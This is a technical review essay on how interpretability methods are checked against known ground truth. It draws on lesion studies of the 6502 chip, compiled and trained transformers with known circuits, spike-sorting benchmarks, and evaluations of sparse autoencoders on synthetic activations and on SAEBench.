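The 6502 has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong, even though damaging some of them stops that game and spares the other two. In an animal, a lesion with this pattern of effects would look like good evidence of specialization. The 6502's transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose that Donkey Kong has to subtract before it can draw its first frame, while the other two games only add. Damage to the subtraction circuit then stops only Donkey Kong, although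 the circuit does the same job in every program that uses it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also attributes the result to generic register or decoding operations that one program happens to use and another doesn't.

How specific a transistor looks also depends on which games are tested and how long they run. If Jonas and Kording had left out Pitfall, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and Pitfall would have been classed as a "Donkey Kong transistor". If they had run the games for longer, a lesion that spared Space Invaders at the start might have crashed it a minute later. The 1,565 harmless lesions don't prove that the games can do without those transistors, because sticking a transistor on changes nothing if it is already on throughout the start-up.

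Jonas and Kording suggest controlling the code that the chip runs. If the processor did the same sum at every step, we could learn much more about the damaged part from a lesion that made the answer wrong. Ablations in game-playing agents and robot policies call for the same caution, because a latent that only one task seems to need may do a general job that the other tasks didn't require.

### Is the chip a fair test?

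Neuroscientists were divided about the paper. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience said they had had the same idea years before, and others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary, rewire themselves as they learn, have backup circuits, and evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications.

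Some of these differences disappear when the subject is a trained network. Like the chip, a network with frozen weights and no random sampling responds the same way to the same input every time. Redundancy is still a problem, because another part may take over after an ablation and lead the experimenter to underestimate what the ablated part normally does. Nobody designed the network's internal parts, so it may also have no clearly separated modules to find. However, a network's activations vary by degrees and may contain nothing like a dominant clock signal, so NMF's poor results on the chip are weak evidence about how NMF or a sparse autoencoder would do on a network. Even if the chip doesn't resemble a network, it is still a counterexample to the inference from "this component matches a real variable" to "we understand the computation".

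The analysis was also a weak test of NMF. Six components can't separately represent the eight bits of a single register, let alone all the registers and the adder. The recordings covered only the start-up of three games, which used a small part of what the processor can do, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. More components, or programs written to exercise one operation at a time, might have revealed more of the processor's hierarchy.

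NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* objects that the study left out stimulation, a powerful method. An experimenter who drove one transistor and watched its output would soon learn what a transistor does, and could then work up through gates to adders. But working upwards requires knowing where one module ends and the next begins, and nobody knows whether the brain has such modules. The article also notes that brain lesions rarely have the all-or-nothing effects seen in the chip. When Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish, the changes in behaviour varied widely, and damage to one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

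The blog post *Brains and Car Engines, revisited* (2017) argues that neuroscience most lacks knowledge of each brain region's inputs and outputs during behaviour. Its example shows why this knowledge may not be enough. Researchers fitted a model to the signals entering and leaving part of the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, while an animal did a memory task. When they blocked that part with a drug, a device running the model restored the animal's performance. But the model worked only for that task and didn't explain how that part of the hippocampus does its job.

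*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which takes the chip study as one of its starting points, proposes that success means producing a faithful, concise summary of the computation. The transistor-level simulation does not meet this standard because it is as complicated as the chip, and neither do the six components, which leave out the computation.

### Transformers with a known program inside

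Researchers can now run the same kind of check on neural networks. A transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words, characters or other symbols). Its attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and its MLP layers transform the information at each position. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to attention heads and MLP layers.

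One program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, each variable has its own directions, perpendicular to those of the other variables, so an experimenter knows what every direction means.

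Lindner and colleagues used this network to compare two ways of compressing its 14 dimensions into 8, PCA and a projection they trained to preserve the network's output and the output of each layer. The trained projection kept the variables needed for the task, mostly in separate dimensions, and dropped the ones that record whether a token is "a", "b" or "c". PCA didn't separate needed variables from unneeded ones in this way, because it keeps whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses it.

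Compression can also invalidate the ground truth. A compressed version of a sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original stored each token's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed version apparently used a single number. Someone who found this new encoding and checked it against the original program would have wrongly rejected it.

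Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that these networks have no superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers by gradient descent to carry out the compiled programs in specified parts of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks have all-or-nothing attention and often have more layers than they need.

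Their method swaps activations between inputs. Suppose a program computes $a+b+c$ by adding $a$ and $b$ first. For the input (1, 2, 3), the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. If we replace the intermediate sum with its value for (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the answer becomes 12. Training rewards the network for answering 12 when the experimenter makes the same swap in the part that is supposed to hold the intermediate sum. Gupta and colleagues found that even after this training, parts with no role in the program could still influence the answer, so they added a penalty for any change in the output when those parts are swapped.

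The resulting benchmark has 86 networks. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and they respond more like them when an automatic method picks out parts to remove. Worryingly, setting the activations of supposedly irrelevant parts to zero has an effect, although replacing them with their average does not. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers distrust zeroing as a test.

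The networks are still tiny, with one algorithm each, and the method doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more compiled programs and kept only the 8 networks that passed a reconstruction check. There is some evidence that ordinary training can lead to similar programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) started with small trained transformers and often extracted a simple RASP program from those that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. This is weak evidence about large language models, which do many tasks at once.

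### Finding a part and explaining it

Most tests on these networks have been about where a computation happens. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits, the parts and connections that carry out a task. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did clearly better than most of the others. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between ACDC and one of the other methods. The ranking by Gupta and colleagues may partly reflect how they made the networks, which they trained until every swap gave the right answer. That training may be why the gradients were very small, and two of the weaker methods rely on gradients. *MIB* (2025), a larger benchmark, includes a network of this kind because a known circuit lets researchers count the correct and false connections a method finds.

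Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested the step that was missing from the chip study. They gave language models the correct circuits from 84 of these networks and asked them to explain what each of the 163 parts does. The models could inspect activations, propose a hypothesis and test it by intervening. The best of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, put 79% of the parts into the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common category. Written descriptions were harder, and the best score, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.59 out of 1, with half marks for a partly correct description. Even when given the circuit and allowed to run experiments, the models often failed to describe a part's function fully correctly.

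Sparse autoencoders have been tested less. Gupta and colleagues left them out because networks that perform one small task have too few features to show superposition. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso trained networks in which several known circuits share an MLP layer, hoping that its units would become polysemantic. They proposed using these networks to test sparse autoencoders, but didn't run that test or check whether the units were polysemantic.

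*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) included a sparse autoencoder in a related test, where the known truth was the process that generated the data. This process moves at random between four hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. X trained small transformers to predict the symbols, sorted their activations into four clusters, and compared the transitions between clusters with the true transitions between states. When the symbols indicated the state fairly clearly, the mismatch was 0.114 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. But an untrained transformer scored 0.120, so almost none of this success came from what the network had learned. A sparse autoencoder with 128 latents didn't improve the recovery of the transitions, though X trained it for only two passes through the data.

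When the symbols carried little information about the state, the clusters did no better than shuffled labels, yet the transformers' predictions were almost as good as possible. The best possible predictor uses the probabilities of all four states, because the symbols don't identify the current one. A method that looks for four distinct states can therefore fail because the network has no such states, even though a four-state process generated the data.

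## Spike sorting tested against recordings with known spikes

An electrode in the brain picks up voltage spikes from every active neuron near its tip. Spike sorting means working out which neuron produced which spike. Some programs use independent component analysis or dictionary learning, but most now filter the voltage, detect candidate spikes, reduce each spike to a few numbers describing its shape and its size on each recording site, and group similar spikes into clusters. Many then average each cluster into a template and search the recording again for places where a template, or a sum of overlapping templates, fits. The result is a set of units, each a list of spike times that should belong to one neuron. Experimenters can sometimes find out when a neuron actually fired, so they can measure how often these lists are wrong.

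### Scoring one unit

Suppose a neuron fired 1,000 times. The closest unit in the program's output has 900 spikes, and 810 of them coincide with real ones to within a fraction of a millisecond. That gives 810 true positives (TP), 90 false positives (FP) and 190 false negatives (FN), and three scores:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=0.90,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=0.81,\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}=0.74.$$

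Low recall mostly makes a neuron seem less active than it is, but low precision can be worse. Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) warn in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* that stray spikes from other cells can create illusory correlations, so that two neurons seem to interact or a neuron seems to respond to a stimulus.

Researchers score the latents of sparse autoencoders in much the same way, often with the F1 score, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$. The unit above has an F1 of 0.85. F1 is never lower than accuracy, and an F1 of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.67, so a cutoff of 0.8 is more lenient for latents scored by F1 than for neurons scored by accuracy.

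### Recording the same neuron twice

The most direct check is a paired recording, in which a second electrode records one of the neurons on its own. In *Accuracy of Tetrode Spike Separation*, Harris, Henze and colleagues (2000) recorded from the hippocampus of anaesthetized rats with a tetrode (a bundle of four wires) while a glass pipette inside one neuron recorded that neuron's spikes. They chose six recordings from three neurons and asked nine people to sort the spikes by hand.

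The results depended heavily on who did the sorting. In one recording of a neuron that fired in bursts, the share of wrongly included spikes ranged from 1.2% to 43.4%. One operator split this neuron into two units, and the unit that matched it better missed 67% of its spikes.

Harris and colleagues also estimated the best possible performance. They used the spike times from the pipette to train a small neural network to find the best ellipsoidal boundary around the neuron's spikes in the full 12-dimensional space of shape measurements. All the operators did worse than this estimate. They could look at only two dimensions at a time, and in the full space the spikes they wrongly included usually lay farther from the cluster's centre than those they wrongly left out. A general-purpose clustering program, with a person merging its surplus clusters afterwards, reduced the errors to 0–8%, close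 to the estimated optimum.

The errors also clustered in time. During ripples, brief episodes when many hippocampal neurons fire together, error rates for one neuron rose to as much as 50%. Spike sorting with a good average score can therefore still fail at the moments that matter most for studying how neurons fire together.

Paired recordings take a lot of work, and each usually gives the true spike times of only one neuron. One later set, included in Magland and colleagues' benchmark, has 15 neurons, but only 11 stand out enough from the noise for any program to sort. A single wrong split or merge can change a program's average accuracy on this set by 0.05, enough to change which program ranks first. A paired recording also can't show that a unit that doesn't match the known neuron is spurious, because it might come from one of the many neurons without a pipette.

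### Simulated and injected spikes

In a full simulation every spike is known, so a unit that matches no simulated neuron is certainly false. But real recordings may differ from the simulation in ways that affect the software. A hybrid recording is a compromise in which the experimenter adds spikes with known shapes and times to a real recording, preserving its noise, background activity and probe movement. Only the added spikes have a known source, so a hybrid recording is no better than a paired one at revealing spurious units.

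Magland and colleagues built SpikeForest, a benchmark that in 2020 had 650 recordings with about 35,000 known units, mostly simulated. For each known unit, it finds the closest unit in each spike-sorting program's output and scores the match. None of the ten programs was best on all 13 groups of recordings, but four were each among the most accurate on at least six. One of the 13 groups had only human sortings, not ground truth, and the developers of the program that came first on it had used the same data.

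On paired recordings most programs had lower precision than recall, while on simulated ones precision was often higher. Magland and colleagues suspect that even sophisticated simulations don't yet reproduce the firing and noise of real recordings. If so, simulations understate the problem of contamination. SpikeForest also didn't penalize spurious units, because it scored only the best match for each known neuron.

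SpikeForest doesn't cover the newest programs. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid benchmark instead, described in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*. They made five versions of each of 96 real recordings from Neuropixels probes, which have hundreds of recording sites, and added ten neurons to each version, for a total of 4,800. The added spikes followed the estimated movement of the probe. Kilosort4 found at least a rough match (an accuracy of 0.2 or more) for 3,652 of the added neurons, compared with 3,046 for the older Kilosort2.5. On neurons that both programs found, Kilosort4 tended to have higher recall but slightly lower precision.

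The added neurons fired at random, averaging 15 spikes a second, whatever their neighbours were doing. Buccino and colleagues list this as a limitation, and given what happened during ripples, it could be a serious one. They also kept the number of added neurons small to avoid changing the recording they were testing on.

Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting*, used simulation to test each step of spike sorting separately. When they gave clustering methods the exact time of every spike, the best method still recovered only 420 of 500 neurons. Most of the neurons it missed had small spikes, and better spike detection would not have recovered them because the method already had every spike time. Results were much worse when the simulated probe moved, even after the software corrected for the movement. The software could estimate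 the movement accurately, but shifting the signals back into place blurred them.

Garcia and colleagues then combined the best method for each step into a new program, Lupin, which beat Kilosort4 on simulated recordings. On three real recordings, where the true spikes were unknown and automatic quality checks were used instead, the two programs were about level. Lupin's parts had been picked on simulated data of the same kind, so it isn't surprising that the advantage shrank. Testing one step at a time is still a good idea for sparse autoencoders, as O'Neill and colleagues did when they supplied the true dictionary and tested only the encoder.

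### When programs disagree

Most recordings have no known spikes, and one substitute is to run several programs and see where they agree. Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, ran six programs on the same 15 minutes of recording from a mouse. Each program returned between 187 and 628 units. The researchers counted two units as the same if their agreement, calculated like accuracy, was at least 0.5. Two units with 1,000 spikes each would need to share 667 to reach that threshold. All six programs agreed on only 33 units, and at least two agreed on 263.

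Buccino and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated recording of 250 neurons. All six programs agreed on 139 units, which the paper reports as 7% of the 1,921 units found. That percentage understates the agreement because the total adds up the six programs' lists, so it counts each unit that all six found six times. The 139 shared units account for 834 of the 1,921 entries, or 43%.

The simulation also showed that almost every false unit was found by only one program. Kilosort2 detected 245 of the 250 neurons well, more than any other program, but it also returned 147 false units, only four of which were also found by another program. Many of the false units had large, clear spikes, so discarding weak units would not have removed them.

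Agreement between programs can therefore be a good filter, but it can also reject real neurons. When fewer than four programs were compared, a significant share of the real neurons found by only one program looked false. The simulated neurons also fired independently, against simple random noise. In a real recording, synchronized firing or a moving probe could cause several programs to make the same mistake.

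For the real recording, Buccino and colleagues had two experts review Kilosort2's output and accept, reject, split or merge units. The experts agreed on 226 of 351 units, or 64%. Of the Kilosort2 units that another program had also found, 85% matched a unit in one expert's list and 90% matched one in the other's. For units that only Kilosort2 had found, the figures were 19% and 24%.

De Preter, Leimer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of spike-sorters in large-scale brainstem recordings*, found a similar pattern with five programs and six recordings from rats. Of 671 distinct units, 73% were found by only one program. Human curators accepted 22% of those, compared with 74% of the units found by at least two programs. But there were so many single-program units that they still made up 108 of the 248 accepted units. Discarding them all would have lost more than two fifths of the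 units the curators accepted.

The curators' decisions could be checked partly independently in the brainstem recordings, because many neurons in this region change their firing in a typical way when an animal pulls its paw back from something painful. The curators judged units by contamination, duplication and whether they lasted through the recording. They removed about 64% of the units that fitted none of the region's known response types, but only about 35% of the units that fitted one. This suggests they were removing junk more often than real neurons, though a real neuron needn't fit a known type.

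### The refractory period

After a spike, a neuron can't fire again for about two milliseconds. If a unit has many spikes closer together than this refractory period, it must contain spikes from more than one source. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a unit's spikes comes from a second neuron that fires independently of the first. Only two spikes from different neurons can violate the refractory period, and a randomly chosen pair comes from different neurons with probability $2f(1-f)$. The unit should therefore have $2f(1-f)$ times as many violations as a completely random spike train with the same firing rate. This ratio is 0.18 for 10% contamination and 0.5 for an even mixture of two neurons.

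Harris and colleagues simulated an even mixture of two neurons and got this value of about one half. But the neurons fired in bursts, so the usual plot of intervals between spikes had tall peaks on either side of the refractory gap, which made the gap look nearly empty. The unit with 43.4% wrong spikes could pass a quick inspection for the same reason. The test also fails if the two neurons are never active at the same time, for example because they respond to different places in a room, since merging them then creates no violations.

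Laboratories combine this test with others. By default, the 2026 pipeline from Buccino and colleagues also rejects units that are absent for more than 20% of a recording and units whose spike sizes suggest that the program missed many of the smaller spikes.

Magland and colleagues used simulated tetrode recordings to check whether such measures predict true accuracy, and found that it depended on the spike sorting program. Refractory violations were informative for IronClust but showed no relation to accuracy for KiloSort or SpyKING CIRCUS. For KiloSort2 and MountainSort4, only the firing rate helped predict accuracy. A quality measure that works for one program may therefore need retesting before anyone uses it with another, and the same caution seems sensible for measures of sparse autoencoder quality.

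### Known concepts in place of a second electrode

In tests on networks, inputs whose relevant properties researchers already know can take the place of pipette recordings from a cell. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used this approach on the language model GPT-2 Small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that do this task and three properties they use: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

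Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary, meaning one computed from the known properties. Each possible value of a property gets a direction, which is the average activation $a$ over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[a\mid \text{the answer is Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[a].$$

Adding the three relevant directions to the overall average approximates the activation for any prompt. To change the answer from Mary to John, they subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $u_{\text{John}}$. They compared the network's next word after this edit with its next word after they inserted the activation from a prompt whose answer was John.

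The supervised dictionary passed these tests, so it served as the standard for judging sparse autoencoders. The comparison tested whether removing one autoencoder latent and adding another could produce the same edit, even if the autoencoder's directions differed from the dictionary's. A standard autoencoder did markedly worse than the dictionary, but two newer types, including TopK, were competitive with it when trained on prompts from this task. Edits were significantly less accurate in a control with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. Standard autoencoders trained on general web text did worse than task-trained ones, both at these edits and at preserving the network's performance. The autoencoders people use in practice are more like the web-trained ones, so the good results may not carry over to them.

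An autoencoder with about 100,000 latents could also pass the editing test without separating anything, because it could have one latent for every combination of names and order. Swapping a single latent would then replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The supervised dictionary resembles the best ellipsoid of Harris and colleagues more than their pipette, because the dictionary and the ellipsoid both use outside knowledge to estimate how well an unsupervised method could do. The pipette recordings showed that a neuron was there and when it fired, while a label shows only that the prompt has a certain property. The evidence that GPT-2 represents that property comes from the edits. The approach also requires someone to know the right properties beforehand, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that finding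 them takes work and that their prompts follow a rigid template.

### Injecting a known feature

Fully synthetic activations, such as those in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), are the counterpart of simulated recordings. The counterpart of a hybrid recording would be a network's real activations with a chosen direction added at chosen tokens. The test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on these activations and look for a latent that matches the added direction. This is a proposal, not an established benchmark, though somebody may have tried it. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), true quality can be computed only on synthetic models, and an injected direction would be a partial exception. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) evaluates activations built from latents that an autoencoder has already learned, but these can't show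 which features the autoencoder misses.

A direction added at random tokens is the easy case, like a neuron that fires independently of its neighbours. A harder test would add a direction $a$ only where the network already has some other feature $b$. If the two are perpendicular and equally strong, the dog-breed example predicts that the autoencoder will learn $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ instead of $a$. That latent would be active at exactly the right tokens, so scoring only the timing would miss the error. Its precision and recall would both be 1, but its cosine similarity with $a$ would be only 0.71.

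Such a test could estimate how often an autoencoder misses or distorts a feature of a given strength and rarity. It couldn't show that any of the other latents are false. It would also reveal little about whether the network uses a feature, because the later layers never learned to use the added direction.

Finding a substitute for the refractory period is harder, because nothing in a network's architecture stops a feature from being active on two tokens in a row. One candidate is a rule that only one of several values can be true at a time. Each prompt above has exactly one correct name, so if a "the answer is Mary" latent and a "the answer is John" latent are both active, at least one seems to be wrong.

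This rule is weaker than the refractory period. It applies only after someone has labelled the latents, and it can't detect a latent that merges Mary and John, which is the kind of error that refractory violations reveal best. The network may also represent both names as possibilities, just as transformers trained on a four-state process apparently had to keep track of several possible states at once. It would be worth checking whether violations predict accuracy where the truth is known, as Magland and colleagues did for spike sorters, before rejecting latents for breaking such a rule.

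## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic activations

An experimenter makes synthetic activations by choosing the feature directions, deciding when each feature is active and adding the active ones together. As with a fully simulated recording, the experimenter can then count the features an autoencoder misses and the latents that match no feature.

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI company Conjecture tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and their activity was correlated. The researchers thought an autoencoder might reconstruct such data well using the wrong directions, and were slightly surprised when a simple one recovered the true directions almost completely. This worked over a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties,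 and with dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true feature set. Below that range of penalties, reconstruction was good but recovery was poor, so they couldn't have found the right penalty from the reconstruction error alone.

### Thirty-two features per dimension

Korznikov and colleagues thought two features per dimension made the problem too easy, because researchers often use dictionaries with 32 or more latents per dimension. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and activated the features independently, about 20 at a time. They also gave the autoencoders two numbers that nobody knows for a real network, the size of the true dictionary and the average number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8.

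The four designs compared differ mainly in how they limit latent activity. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents active per sample, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch, so the number varies between samples. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders must also reconstruct the data from small groups of latents alone.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although these three designs explained about 67% of the variance. TopK had the same data, number of latents and kind of one-pass encoder, so these did not prevent the other designs from recovering the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternatives. Copying TopK's weights into a failing design and measuring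 the error would test this. If the error fell, training had missed a better solution, and if it rose, the wrong features fit that design better.

In the second setting, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

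These percentages look less bad if we weight features by how often they occur. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If the 43% that TopK found are roughly the most common ones, the features it missed hardly matter for reconstruction, and most of its remaining error must come from imprecise directions or wrong strengths. But a researcher may be looking for a rare feature, and explained variance barely drops when one is missing. No design found the rare features in this setting, so the results also don't show that they could have been found.

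### Choosing how many latents may be active

Researchers call the average number of active latents L0, and usually treat choosing it as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that L0 can have a correct value, and that other values produce wrong features. Their synthetic data had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The features had random correlations, and an average of 11 were active at once. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features.

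A small example shows why too few active latents cause mixing. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ have strength 1 when present, and the limit leaves no room for a latent that represents $a$. Overall, $a$ is present in 40% of samples, so the autoencoder's constant bias term adds $0.4a$ to every reconstruction. But $a$ is present in 60% of the samples that contain $b$. On those samples the mean squared error along $a$ is

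$$0.6(1-0.4)^2+0.4(0-0.4)^2=0.28.$$

If the latent for $b$ adds another $0.2a$, the error falls to 0.24. This improves the reconstruction of the whole activation, but the latent now represents $b$ less accurately. If $a$ were rarer than usual alongside $b$, subtracting some of $a$ would reduce the error instead.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw both effects in a five-feature test. They started the autoencoder at the true dictionary and set L0 to 1.8 when the true value was 2, and training moved it away from that dictionary. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. In the 50-feature test with an L0 of 5, the learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, under the same limit, had 4.88. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and on such a plot the correct autoencoder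 would look worse than the learned one.

Allowing too many active latents causes a different problem, because the limit no longer constrains the dictionary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of a toy network with 8 dimensions and 22 well-represented features. With four active latents, all 22 features had a close match in the dictionary. With 13, the reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller, but only 11% of the features had a close match. Eight suitable directions are enough to reconstruct any point in an eight-dimensional space, so a dictionary with 13 active latents can reconstruct the data without containing the true features.

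A penalty on activity doesn't reliably prevent this. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on nested features, like the dog breeds, under ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. Reconstruction was nearly perfect every time, but no run recovered the full dictionary, and about ten times too many latents were active. No run merged the nested features either, although merging is the best solution in theory for two of the ten combinations. The dictionary that minimizes the loss may therefore be a poor guide to the one training produces.

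For real networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training autoencoders at several values of L0 and measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of latent directions. Latents that contain pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, and on the synthetic data the average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at picking the best one, because the average can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

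### A larger and less tidy test

*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, adds structure that the simpler tests leave out. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Of all the features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. The whole set also has weaker correlations, and feature frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%. The researchers recommend an autoencoder with only 4,096 latents, reasoning that autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

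The benchmark scores directions with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average cosine after one-to-one matching. It scores timing with F1, comparing each latent with the feature it matches best. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so missing information in the activations doesn't explain most of the autoencoders' shortfall.

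Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time based on what the earlier ones left unexplained, gave the best reconstruction but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less variance. O'Neill and colleagues had found that a one-pass encoder can't always infer the right code, but here a more powerful procedure exploited accidental overlaps between features.

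Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between true features and their nearest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The two papers used different scores and training settings. *SynthSAEBench* tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka an improved method of reviving inactive latents. A poor result may therefore be due as much to the training as to the design.

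### Data that suit the method

All these data sets consist of fixed directions added together, with few active at once, as sparse autoencoders assume. Real networks may not work this way. For example, some concepts in language models seem to have circular representations, which no single direction captures. *SynthSAEBench* is meant as a minimum requirement. Because the features in synthetic data are linear by construction, nonlinear features can't explain an autoencoder's failures there, though people often blame them for failures on language models.

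I find this reply persuasive only where the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other ways, and crowding, for one, might make it harder.

In *SynthSAEBench*, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, roughly what a billion random directions would give in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for the 3,200 directions that Korznikov and colleagues placed in 100 dimensions, so their data may be more crowded than a real network, even though the features are independent. This crowding didn't prevent TopK from achieving a near-perfect result when features were equally common, but it may have contributed to the failures when frequencies were unequal.

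Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, TopK lost its advantage, and versions with frozen random parts scored about as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setting. Alternatively, the tests used on real models may not distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones.

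### Auditing the standard benchmarks

David Chanin examined that possibility in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. Chanin checked whether a test gives the same score when repeated, whether its scores improve as an autoencoder trains, and whether they agree with the ground truth on synthetic data.

To measure repeatability, Chanin ran each test five times on one fixed autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If the standard deviation of these scores is $s$, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the 95% threshold uses the multiplier 2.776 from the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96:

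$$|\Delta|^*=2.776\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.93\,s.$$

For one version of a test called TPP, $s$ was 0.021, so two autoencoders' scores must differ by at least 0.083 to be told apart. The average score was only 0.094, so even a large relative difference, such as 0.09 versus 0.15, could easily be noise. For the probing test sae-probes, $s$ was 0.002 and the threshold 0.008. These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating a test, so a claim that one design is better than another must also allow for differences between training runs.

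TPP (targeted probe perturbation) trains a classifier for each of several professions, removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, and checks whether the others still work. SCR (spurious correlation removal) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. SCR then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In both tests, the experimenter chooses how many latents to remove.

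When Chanin tracked four autoencoders through training, TPP scores fell for all four if the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell for two of the four even at the usual setting of 10. These drops could reflect a real decline, since training with too low an L0 can move an autoencoder away from the true features. Comparison with known features gives stronger evidence that the scores are unreliable. Across 35 autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench*, TPP at its usual setting had a rank correlation of −0.03 with MCC. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when it removed 10 latents but −0.64 when it removed 500, so at 500 the autoencoders that matched the true features better tended to get worse scores. Even at the usual setting, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

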